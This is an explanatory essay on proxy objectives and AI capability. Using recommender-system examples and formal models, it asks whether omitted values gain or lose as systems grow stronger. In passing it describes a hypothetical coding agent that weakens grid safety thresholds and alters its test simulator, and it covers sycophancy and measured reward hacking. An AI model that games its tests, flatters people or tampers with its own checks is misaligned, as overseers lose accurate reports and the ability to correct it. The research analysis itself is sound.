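# Does growing AI capability relax trade-offs between human values, or does the stated objective absorb the gains?

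## Proxies, omitted values and what more capability can mean

People give an AI system an objective by writing one down or by training the system on examples and ratings. The objective almost never covers everything they care about. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about what happens to the omitted values as systems grow more capable. On the relaxation view, a capable system makes so much more possible that the omitted values can gain too. On the absorption view, the system puts every gain into its objective, so the omitted values end up no better off, or worse. The problem is older than AI. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) builds on a 1991 proof by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that agents with several tasks shift effort toward the ones that are easy to measure.

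Video recommendation is a small example. In a post on the history of its recommender, YouTube explains that it once relied on clicks, found that people clicked on videos they didn't go on to watch, and added watch time as a signal in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%. The company thought the change served viewers better, but it concedes that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of the post's writer staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, add a less flattering explanation that is compatible with YouTube's, which is that watch time converts directly into advertising. They consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks what viewers value in retrospect.

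YouTube now describes its recommendation system as optimizing for more than watch time. It surveys viewers to estimate "valued watchtime", and its help page lists long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal. The Mozilla Foundation disputes how much has changed and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. The recommender in the rest of this section is therefore a simplification. Its designers care about users' well-being but reward it only for watch time.

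### The terms

The *principal* is the person or group a system is meant to act for, here the designers. The *proxy* is the objective the system optimizes, here watch time. Well-being is an *omitted attribute*, something the principal values but the proxy does not include.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation formally and illustrates it with a recommender. The recommender's designers care about four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being) and value their sum. The squares of the four can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a screen. A version with two attributes is enough here. Let w be watch time and v be well-being, and suppose the designers value w + v, subject to w² + v² ≤ B. Because of the squares, each further unit of either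 attribute uses up more of B than the one before.

The *budget* B is the total resource the system can allocate, which starts at 100. The *feasible set* contains every state the system could bring about with its resources and technology, which here means every pair of w and v that satisfies the constraint. The *floor* b is the lowest level the system can drive an omitted attribute to. Suppose it is 3 for well-being, because viewers who feel any worse delete the app.

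Two attributes are *rivalrous* when they need the same resource, so that more of one leaves less for the other. For example, an hour spent watching clips in the evening leaves one less hour for sleep. In *joint production*, effort on one attribute also raises the other. YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. In the model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, better recommendations move viewers from a popular default to the title they would like best, and lead some who would otherwise have watched nothing to watch something, so engagement rises and viewers' own preferences are better satisfied.

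### Both views at their strongest

On the relaxation view, trade-offs hurt because resources are scarce, so anything that multiplies resources should soften them. The investment firm Khosla Ventures predicts that AI will generate more than enough wealth for everyone, provided that societies handle the transition correctly, which is a large condition. A more careful version requires very little of the AI systems. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even a slight regard for human welfare by AIs could leave people with an unrestricted quality of life, because such a life would take relatively meager resources. A small share of a large enough total would cover them. Where joint production holds, the omitted attributes don't need even that share, since they rise as a by-product.

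According to the absorption view, having more resources does not by itself change who gets them. A system that maximizes watch time treats every free hour of attention as possible watch time, and there is no level of watch time beyond which it leaves the rest for other values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the optimization of such a proxy settles, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Greater intelligence does not supply the missing values either. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe the orthogonality thesis, the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. They also note that more resources help with nearly every goal, which gives capable agents a reason to gather them.

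Absorption can happen even when a platform deliberately pushes the other way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a temporary campaign for digital well-being on a content platform. The campaign changed what users saw, their responses gave the recommender fresh data, and the evidence suggests that the recommender's updated policy then produced higher engagement, against the campaign's purpose. (It also matched content to users better, so they may have got something out of it.)

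### Possible states and chosen states

Much of the disagreement between the relaxation and absorption views arises because the first is about which states become possible, while the second is about which of the possible states the system selects.

With a budget of 100, the recommender pushes well-being down to its floor of 3 and watch time up to about 9.5. Quadrupling the budget to 400 makes a state with 12 units of watch time and 16 of well-being feasible. That state is better on both counts, so the relaxation view is right that the conflict has eased. But the recommender's objective omits well-being, so it selects the state with the most watch time, which has 19.8 units of watch time and still only 3 of well-being.

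More capability can make an outcome that serves more values possible, but the relaxation view needs a further premise to show that the system would choose it. One sufficient premise is joint production, in which pursuing the proxy also produces the omitted value. If each unit of watch time brought half a unit of well-being without using more of the budget, the same recommender, still maximizing only watch time, would raise well-being from 5 to 10 when the budget quadrupled. Another is that a principal notices the problem and rewrites the proxy. A third is that the system already gives well-being some weight of its own. Wang and Huang represent this third possibility with an *alignment gap*, λ, the share of a system's behaviour driven by its evaluation signal rather than by the principal's full objective. At λ = 0 the system shares all the principal's values, while the recommender here has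 λ = 1 and pursues only the proxy.

Including an attribute in the objective does not guarantee that an agent will preserve it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a restaurant agent that values both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Depending on how much satisfaction the agent will give up to serve more meals, its best feasible option can be to sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though it always prefers more satisfaction, other things equal. Cross and colleagues show that such an objective exists, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

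The absorption view assumes that the attributes compete, that the objective gives the omitted one no weight, and that the optimization is thorough enough to push that attribute to its floor. These assumptions are easy to overlook because the simple recommender satisfies all of them. When they hold, how bad the result is depends on how low the floor is.

### Four meanings of "more capable"

"More capable" covers several different changes, and they do not all push the same way.

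One meaning of more capability is more thorough optimization within a fixed feasible set. The system gets better at finding the highest-scoring states, but no new states become possible. Cross and colleagues formalize this as optimizing power, a number k that starts at zero, where the probabilities of world states are unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states where the target is near its maximum. One such optimizer multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the agent's value function, and rescales the results to sum to one.

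Suppose the recommender takes over from a simple chronological feed with watch time 5 and well-being 8, which uses 89 of the 100 units. Using the idle 11 units raises watch time to 6 without reducing well-being, so the designers' total rises from 13 to 14. After that, every gain in watch time reduces well-being. The total rises to 14.1 where the two are equal and then falls to 12.5, below where it began. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar course in the training of language models. Early on, a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but under further optimization superficial features come to dominate the score. The survey uses *reward hacking* to mean scoring well on the measured objective without achieving what it was meant to measure. So this kind of capability supports the absorption view, at least after an early stretch in which everybody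 gains. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call a formal version of the pattern Goldilocks' law. In their model, a suitably constrained agent with a flawed proxy can do better than an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, but a sufficiently capable agent with a flawed proxy brings catastrophe.

A larger budget works differently. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent divides a finite amount of effort, such as computation, among the several dimensions of quality that its principal cares about, and B is the total. Raising B keeps every old state available and adds new ones with more of everything. The increase from 100 to 400 showed that a pure proxy can still absorb the entire gain, even though a larger budget seems to be the best case for the relaxation view.

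Technology can also change how much of one attribute the system must give up to get more of another. With a budget of 100 and watch time held at 8, 36 units remain for well-being, enough to bring it to 6. If an invention cuts the units needed for any level of well-being to a quarter, the same 36 bring it to 12. The recommender still keeps well-being at 3, even though this change too looks like relaxation. Keeping it there now takes 2.25 units instead of 9, and the recommender uses the saving to raise watch time from 9.5 to 9.9. Technology can also make the trade-off worse. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarizes work by Anwar and Hardt on the gap between what tempts users and what serves them in the long run. A recommender can exploit that gap by steering people to options with high engagement and low satisfaction, and one that models temptation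 more accurately would presumably need less of its budget to do so.

Finally, a system can have longer reach, meaning that it can affect parts of the world it couldn't before. Longer reach lowers the floor. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An agent that acts at random does little harm, because even getting a code change accepted takes real competence. A very capable agent, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests, could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. If the recommender gains control of night-time notifications and the floor drops from 3 to 0, watch time rises by less than half a point, to 10, and well-being loses all 3 points. The designers' total falls from 12.5 to 10. Of the four meanings, this one supports the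 absorption view most clearly, because the proxy gains so little from the omitted attribute's loss.

Systems rarely change in only one of these ways. A new model may combine more training, more computing power and more tools, so a finding that "stronger models" treat omitted values better or worse does not show which of these changes was responsible.

### Three tests of "better off"

Whether an omitted attribute has gained also depends on which of three measures is used. The first is its absolute level, here whether there is more well-being than before. The second is its share of resources, here v² divided by B. The third is the distance from the *first-best*, the allocation that a system sharing all the principal's values would choose with the same budget. In the example, the first-best splits the budget evenly between watch time and well-being, and the distance is how far the designers'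 total value falls short of what the first-best would give.

| | Budget 100 | Budget 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| Well-being (absolute level) | 3 | 3 |
| Well-being's share of the budget | 9% | 2.25% |
| Designers' total value | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| First-best total value | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| Distance from the first-best | 1.6 | 5.5 |

The same change looks different on each of three measures. The level of well-being is unchanged, its share has fallen by three quarters, and the shortfall has more than tripled.

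Which test matters depends on what is at stake. If people need a certain amount of something and no more, the absolute level is the right test. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on this, since humanity could live very well on a minute portion of what AI systems control. That future passes the test of level but fails the test of share about as badly as possible without extinction. Share is the better test when the worry is influence over what happens next. The distance from the first-best reveals a loss that comparing before and after would miss. At a budget of 400, the designers' total is 22.8, well above even the best they could have had at 100, so they might reasonably be pleased with their recommender, but a system that shared their values would have given them 28.3.

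## Models in which the objective gives omitted values no weight

The two-attribute recommender is a small case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model. Their result covers any number of attributes and a wide range of resource limits. The short proof shows why none of a growing budget goes to the attributes that the proxy omits, and which assumptions a defender of the relaxation view has to reject.

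### The model

A state of the world is a list s of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. The principal's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better when the others stay the same. The proxy is also continuous and strictly increasing, but it depends on only J < L of the attributes.

A state s is feasible if it satisfies a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, and keeps each attribute i at or above a floor bᵢ. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses scarce resources.

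The system starts from an initial state and changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible set. In the long run it brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this complete optimization. They assume nothing about the route the system takes, so the principal knows in advance only that the proxy will go up.

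### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

If the system settles at a state s\*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there (Theorem 1). To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some omitted attribute k is above its floor at s\*.

1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε, without going below the floor. The proxy does not depend on k, so its value stays the same.
2. C is strictly increasing, so C is now below zero. Some of the resource is free.
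3. C is continuous, so there is room to raise some attribute j in the proxy by a small amount δ while keeping C ≤ 0.
4. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so it is now higher than it was at s\*. But s\* was supposed to be the state where the proxy is highest, which is a contradiction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the resource limit constant. To see what growth does, write the constraint as c(s) ≤ B, where c(s) is the amount of resources that state s uses. Setting C = c − B recovers their version, and C is continuous and strictly increasing whatever B is. So the same four steps work at a budget of 100, at 400, and at any budget large enough to pay for the floors. The level of the omitted attributes at the proxy's optimum does not depend on B at all. (In a different model, Wang and Huang do vary the budget with the objective fixed, and they conjecture that over some range the principal's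 welfare falls as the budget grows.)

This result states the absorption view very clearly, but it concerns the omitted attributes, not the principal's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the principal cares enough about the attributes in the proxy, putting everything into them could be the right choice.

### Four attributes and two budgets

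In the paper's four-attribute recommender, the designers put advertising revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. They leave out content diversity, which is costly to measure, and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose for the proxy.

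The example needs floors at zero because its constraint caps the sum of the squares, which is strictly increasing only for values of zero or more. Below zero, making well-being worse would use up resources instead of freeing them. With these floors, the optimum is easy to calculate for any budget.

| | Budget 100 | Budget 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement under the proxy | 7.07 each | 14.14 each |
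| Diversity and well-being under the proxy | 0 each | 0 each |
| Total under the proxy | 14.14 | 28.28 |
| First-best allocation | 5 each | 10 each |
| First-best total | 20 | 40 |

Diversity and well-being gain nothing from the larger budget, as the theorem requires. But the total is 28.28, which is higher than the 20 that the designers could have had at best with the old budget. The total under the proxy is √(2B), so it exceeds 20 whenever the budget is above 200. Designers who began with 5 of everything and then gave this recommender four times the budget would lose all their diversity and well-being but still be better off by their own measure.

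*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the model, calls the distance from the first-best *ideal proxy loss* and the shortfall in utility from the starting point *actual proxy loss*. For designers who start with 5 of everything, both losses are 5.86 at a budget of 100. At a budget of 400, the ideal loss has doubled to 11.72, while the actual loss is −8.28, which is a gain.

The gain depends on utility being the sum of the attributes, which lets enough revenue make up for a complete lack of well-being. Suppose instead that the designers need all four attributes, and that their utility is the product of the four. Theorem 1 still applies, because its proof uses only the proxy and the constraint. The first-best is then worth 625 at a budget of 100 and 10,000 at 400, but the proxy's optimum is worth zero at every budget.

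A small change in the floors makes this result less stark. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below 1, the proxy's optimum is worth 49 at a budget of 100 and 199 at 400, so the designers do gain from growth, but they would need a budget of 1,252 to get back to 625. If utility is instead the level of the worst-off attribute, utility stays at the floor however large the budget grows.

Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, to distinguish these cases. It holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Neth finds the condition plausible wherever omitted attributes contribute significantly to value.

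But whether Actual Balance holds can depend on the budget, because a larger budget adds feasible states. With additive utility and each attribute starting at 5, the best state without any well-being totals 17.3 at a budget of 100, so the condition holds. At a budget of 400 it totals 34.6, so the condition fails. With a product utility, the condition holds at every budget. The model therefore gives the relaxation view some support, but only if the principal accepts substitutes for the omitted values.

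### How bad the floor can be

Theorem 2 concerns how much harm an incomplete proxy can do. It relies on a condition called *compactness*, which requires that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set, whether or not they respect the floors. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad.

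Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when compactness holds, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, optimizing the proxy leaves utility at or below that level if the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that when compactness fails, this result is false for at least one incomplete proxy.

Neth gives an example of such an escape. Utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so every such trade raises utility. This depends on the choice of proxy, because a system maximizing x would give up y instead and lose one unit of utility with each trade.

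Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when compactness is likely to hold. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If every attribute has diminishing returns, in the sense that its sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, then compactness holds under some technical conditions.

In a simple case, true utility is U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y), the constraint is x + y ≤ B, and the proxy omits y. Each extra unit of x or y adds less utility than the last, and utility falls faster and faster as either drops further below zero. A system optimizing the proxy lowers y to its minimum and raises x as far as the constraint allows.

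| Budget | Floor of y | x | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −1.0 |
| 10 | −5 | 15 | −148.4 |
| 100 | −5 | 105 | −148.4 |

A system with a budget of 100 and a floor of −5 leaves the principal with a utility of about −148.4, compared with −1.0 for a system with a budget of 10 and a floor of 0. All of the harm comes from the lower floor, meaning the system's longer reach, and the tenfold increase in budget has almost no effect. In exchange for the harm, the principal gets five extra units of x, which are worth less than 0.00005 even at a budget of 10. Lowering the floor only a little further, to −6.9, brings utility to about −1,000.

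Longer reach can also have benefits. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that an agent's reach changes which problems it works on, so a somewhat misaligned but highly capable agent might still be worth delegating to if it gains access to better problems. In the exponential example, no such benefit could compensate the principal, because x can never contribute more than zero. Where benefits have no such ceiling, they could outweigh the losses.

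Neth makes two objections to Theorem 2. The first is that it proves too little, because it is conditional on a low floor and the floor might be high. Suppose two attributes x and y can't fall below zero, utility is their sum and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximizes x ends with a total utility of about 4.25. A principal who started at 3 and 3, with a total of 6, loses from this, but one who started at 2 and 2, with a total of 4, gains slightly. The second objection is that the compactness condition is too strong. It rules out every utility function with a worst possible value, and surely a bad proxy can do serious damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem's "arbitrarily bad" is therefore a stronger claim than the absorption view needs, and Actual Balance is closer to what is at issue.

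### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The simpler one is to prevent the system from affecting the omitted attributes. The principal then uses the full utility function as the proxy, with the omitted attributes fixed at their initial values. The proxy equals true utility in every state the system can reach, so increasing the proxy also increases true utility.

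Suppose the four-attribute recommender starts with 5 of everything and the budget rises from 100 to 400. With diversity and well-being frozen at 5, the system raises revenue and engagement to 13.2 each, which brings the total for all four attributes to 36.5. The total would be 28.3 without the restriction, and the first-best is 40. Product utility rises from 625 to 4,375 instead of falling to zero.

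Freezing prevents the loss and gives the principal most of the benefit, but the omitted attributes get none of it. Their share of the budget falls from a half to an eighth, and they stay at 5, whereas a system that shared the designers' values would have raised them to 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the restriction is hard to implement, because it means keeping a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A referee who reviewed their paper for the NeurIPS conference in 2020 raised the more basic problem that keeping things constant can itself be harmful. If a growing tree's height is not in the proxy, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back. The restriction makes sense only where the system is the sole source of change, since freezing omitted values that would have improved without any help is a loss.

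### Correcting the proxy along the way

The other remedy is for the principal to check the state of the world at regular intervals, and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. These checks alone do not guarantee a benefit, because between two of them a system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Against the worst such system, the principal can do no better than switch it off immediately, which yields no benefit.

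Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to use the freed resources for the proxy. They then show that the principal can choose a temporarily safe proxy made up of the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, the ones the principal currently cares about most per unit of resource. Close enough to the current state, any gain in this proxy also increases utility. The principal has to choose a new proxy or stop the system before it leaves that neighbourhood.

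The guarantee holds only if people review the system before it can change the world enough to leave the neighbourhood, which means its speed multiplied by the time between reviews must be smaller than the distance to the edge.

In the two-attribute recommender with a budget of 100, watch time starts at 6 and well-being at 8. The lower attribute is the more sensitive one, so the designers choose watch time as the proxy. Watch time can rise by 1.07, to 7.07, before further gains reduce the total. If it rises by 0.15 a day, it is at 7.05 by the first weekly review, just below that limit. If it rises by 0.5 a day, it is at 9.5 by then, well-being is at 3.1, close to its floor of 3, and the total has fallen from 14 to 12.6. To restore the guarantee, the designers would have to review the system about every two days.

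Principals therefore need to review a system ten times as often if it works ten times as fast, and the model does not assume that people get quicker as their systems improve. A larger budget partly offsets this. With a budget of 400 and proportionally higher starting levels, watch time can rise by 2.1 before it does harm. But if a system has four times the budget and also works four times as fast, the designers have half as long to react.

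In the model, the designers can recover from a late review by adding well-being to the proxy and having the recommender restore it, because any feasible state can be reached again. This assumption is generous. Where some losses are permanent, a system that is fast enough can cause them between reviews, and the next correction cannot undo them.

Combining the two remedies gives the most favourable result in the paper. At each review, the principal builds a proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best achievable outcome. With a budget of 400, the recommender would end at 10 of each attribute, so all of them would share in the gains.

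Working out the sensitivities is difficult because the principal must know both the utility function and the constraint. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that a principal who could write down the true utility function could just use it as the objective. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value.

Neth suggests a more modest procedure of optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better one. The principal only has to know whether utility is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, since harm may appear late and unrelated events may affect utility at the same time. The delay matters more with a fast system, which changes more of the world before the harm becomes visible. The procedure also assumes that the system lets people switch it off.

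### Which assumptions matter most

Another NeurIPS referee wrote that the strict-increase assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model "are doing a lot of work". The referee is right, and the proof of Theorem 1 shows where the result depends on them.

The final step requires a proxy that always improves with more of some attribute. If the designers instead gave the recommender credit for watch time only up to 8 units, a budget of 100 would still allow up to 6 units of well-being. The recommender would gain nothing by lowering well-being to 3 or raising it to 6. The first step requires that the proxy give attribute k no weight, because with even a little weight, lowering k would reduce the proxy's value.

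The second step requires that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, which rules out joint production. If unhappy viewers watch less, for example, reducing their well-being frees no attention for watch time, and the argument does not apply. The theorem therefore does not refute the version of the relaxation view that relies on joint production, because it assumes that joint production does not occur.

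This is reassuring only to the extent that joint production lasts as systems become more capable. Plausibly, it often won't, because many things that people value rise and fall together in states that are easy to reach, and separating them takes skill. A crude recommender may have no better way to raise watch time than to find videos people enjoy, while a more skilful one can also find videos that people keep watching without enjoying them. Neth makes the related point that correlations between a proxy and what people value can disappear under optimization pressure, and suggests that the push towards the floors explains why.

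Some links between a proxy and a goal are causal and hard to break. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart*, a post on LessWrong, treats whether a link holds as an empirical question about the causal structure behind the proxy and the goal, and leaves open which kind of structure AI training has. As a hopeful sign, it mentions that language models' capabilities are correlated strongly enough for a single index to combine 37 benchmarks. That seems like weak evidence here, because skill at mathematics and skill at programming may well improve together without improving anything that the objective omits.

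Statistical dependence between a goal and its discrepancy from the proxy does not always prevent overoptimization either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption, common in earlier work, that the two are independent. When extreme values of both are very rare, allowing dependence does not change the kind of effect that optimizing the proxy has. They also construct an example in which the goal rarely takes extreme values, the discrepancy takes them more often, and overoptimization still occurs.

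The remaining assumption is complete optimization, and relaxing it can allow a larger budget to raise a value the objective omits. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. Suppose a quantilizer runs the two-attribute recommender with floors at zero, picking uniformly at random from the 10% of feasible states with the most watch time. Well-being averages 2.3 at a budget of 100 and 4.5 at a budget of 400, whereas a complete optimizer would leave it at zero in both cases.

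An omitted attribute can gain from a larger budget when the system optimizes loosely, even though the proxy gives it no weight. The gain disappears if the system also becomes more thorough. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% at a budget of 400 leaves well-being at 2.1 on average, slightly below its average with a quarter of the resources. These figures assume that all feasible states are equally likely, which is convenient but unrealistic, though a larger budget and more thorough optimization would have opposing effects under many other assumptions too.

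Marklund and colleagues prove Goldilocks' law for an agent that is penalized for departing from an uninformed baseline policy. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will make the agent do better than the baseline, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof shows only that such a level exists, so a designer cannot use it to work out how much pressure is right. In practice, developers limit the pressure by keeping a model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also restrict how much value a system can produce.

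## Models in which the objective gives omitted values some weight

The zero-weight theorem doesn't cover a system that gives even slight weight to what its evaluation leaves out. Economists have studied such agents for decades, since most employees care a little about the parts of their work that nobody measures.

### Teachers and contractors

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills tested and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. They thought a fixed wage would be better.

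In the model, an agent spreads effort over several tasks at a personal cost, and the principal can pay only for what the principal can measure. If two tasks compete for the agent's attention, paying more for one pulls effort away from the other. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking. Leaving out measurement noise, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

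a = v₁ − v₂ · (c₁₂ / c₂₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The fraction c₁₂/c₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost function, is the amount of effort on higher-order thinking that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1. If the tasks compete (c₁₂ > 0) and each unit displaces half a unit, the school should pay 0.5. If the tasks are complements (c₁₂ < 0), a form of joint production, and each unit of effort on basic skills brings half a unit more of the other kind, it should pay 1.5.

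Holmström and Milgrom also explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. They assume that a contractor enjoys working up to some limit and, within that limit, doesn't mind how the time is divided between speed and attention to detail. On a fixed wage, the contractor will divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, will lead the contractor to devote all the time to speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus.

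This is extreme absorption, and it happens because the contractor is indifferent. A contractor who preferred careful work would give up only some of it for a small bonus.

### The alignment gap

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposed using the economics of incomplete contracts to understand AI alignment. Wang and Huang's March 2026 preprint applies the multitask model in particular, and assumes the agent gives some weight to unmeasured work.

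The evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions of quality that the principal cares about, while the agent divides its budget B among all N. Effort on any dimension has diminishing returns, and the first little bit of effort on a completely neglected dimension is extremely productive. The principal gives each dimension a weight w, and the evaluation rewards each measured dimension at a rate r. The agent's own weights mix the two:

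- for a measured dimension, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unmeasured dimension, (1 − λ)w

Wang and Huang divide the agent's weight by the principal's to get a *distortion index*, and use it to predict where an agent will put too much or too little effort. For an unmeasured dimension, the index is 1 − λ. One of their examples is sycophancy. If the people who rate a model's answers struggle to tell "correct but uncomfortable" from "incorrect but pleasing", the reward overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the model learns to flatter.

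The alignment gap λ has a clear meaning only when the rewards r and the principal's weights w are on the same scale. For example, an agent with λ = 0.5 and rewards nine times the principal's weights behaves exactly like one with λ = 0.9 and rewards equal to those weights.

Proposition 1 is that unmeasured dimensions get less effort than in the first-best. A short argument shows why.

1. At the agent's optimum, moving a little effort from one dimension to another gains nothing. So the agent's weight times the return to further effort is the same for every dimension. The first-best meets the same condition with the principal's weights.
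2. Dividing all the agent's weights by 1 − λ doesn't change its choices. The unmeasured dimensions then have exactly the principal's weights, while the measured ones have larger weights than the principal would give them.
3. Suppose the unmeasured dimensions got their first-best effort or more. To satisfy the condition in step 1, the measured dimensions would need more than their first-best effort, and the total would exceed B. So the unmeasured dimensions must get less.

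The argument needs λ to be above 0 and below 1. At λ = 1 the unmeasured dimensions have no weight and get nothing.

### What a larger budget does

Suppose the budget grows while the weights stay the same. Adding effort to any dimension lowers the return to further effort there, so the agent can keep the weighted returns equal only by adding effort to every dimension. Every omitted attribute therefore gains in absolute terms as long as λ is below 1.

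One example has two equally valuable dimensions, one measured and one omitted, with w = r = 1 and λ = 0.9. The agent gives the measured dimension a weight of 1 and the omitted one a weight of 0.1. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so the omitted dimension gets 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, of the budget.

| | Budget 100 | Budget 5,050 | Budget 10,000 |
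|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted attribute | 0.995 | 7.07 | 9.95 |
| Omitted attribute in the first-best | 7.07 | 50.2 | 70.7 |
| Total value | 10.9 | 77.8 | 109 |
| First-best total | 14.1 | 100.5 | 141 |
| Distance from the first-best | 3.2 | 22.7 | 32 |

A hundredfold increase in the budget raises the omitted attribute tenfold. Its share of the budget doesn't change, and total value stays at 77% of the first-best, but the absolute shortfall also grows tenfold. With λ = 1, the omitted attribute would be zero in all three columns.

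The omitted attribute's gains start from a very low base. If a principal had 7.07 of each attribute at a budget of 100 and then handed the work to this agent, the omitted attribute would fall to about 1. The budget would have to grow to about 5,050 to bring it back to 7.07.

Delegating the work could still be sensible. The agent's total equals what a perfectly aligned agent would produce with 60% of the budget, so a principal who would produce less than that alone gains by delegating. Similarly, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational with much less alignment.

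How fast the omitted attribute recovers depends on the assumption about returns. Suppose quality is ln(1 + e), where e is effort, so that returns diminish faster than with square roots and the first unit of effort is no longer extremely productive. The agent then ignores the omitted attribute until the budget passes 9. Beyond that point, it gives the attribute a larger share of each added unit of effort than it would with square roots, and the attribute regains its old first-best level at a budget of 559. The gap between the agent's total and the first-best total stays at 1.1 however large the budget grows.

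With constant returns, by contrast, the agent puts everything into the measured dimension at every budget, even though it gives the omitted one a tenth of the weight. Cross and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a restaurant agent values its customers' satisfaction but may still sacrifice all of it. So a little weight helps only if returns to the proxy diminish enough, and a system that keeps finding new ways to raise its proxy may not reach diminishing returns for a long time.

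### If the alignment gap grows with capability

The favourable result also depends on holding λ fixed as B rises. In the square-root example, if λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while the budget grows from 100 to 10,000, the omitted attribute rises only from 0.995 to 1.000. If λ rises to 0.995 instead, the omitted attribute falls by half. The omitted attribute gains only if its weight, 1 − λ, shrinks more slowly than the square root of the budget grows.

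λ may not stay constant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats alignment as something that people have to keep maintaining. In its model, the pressure on alignment to drift increases as the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can feasibly check. Past a certain point, a fixed amount of human oversight can't sustain alignment, which decays unless people add oversight or make it more effective.

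More training could also change λ directly, if developers get extra capability by rewarding a model more strongly for its score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, reports results for two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a benchmark for reward hacking with tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and a variant with further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this evidence suggestive and notes that it comes from one model family. The exploit rate also doesn't measure λ, since a model may exploit more flaws because it has become better at finding them.

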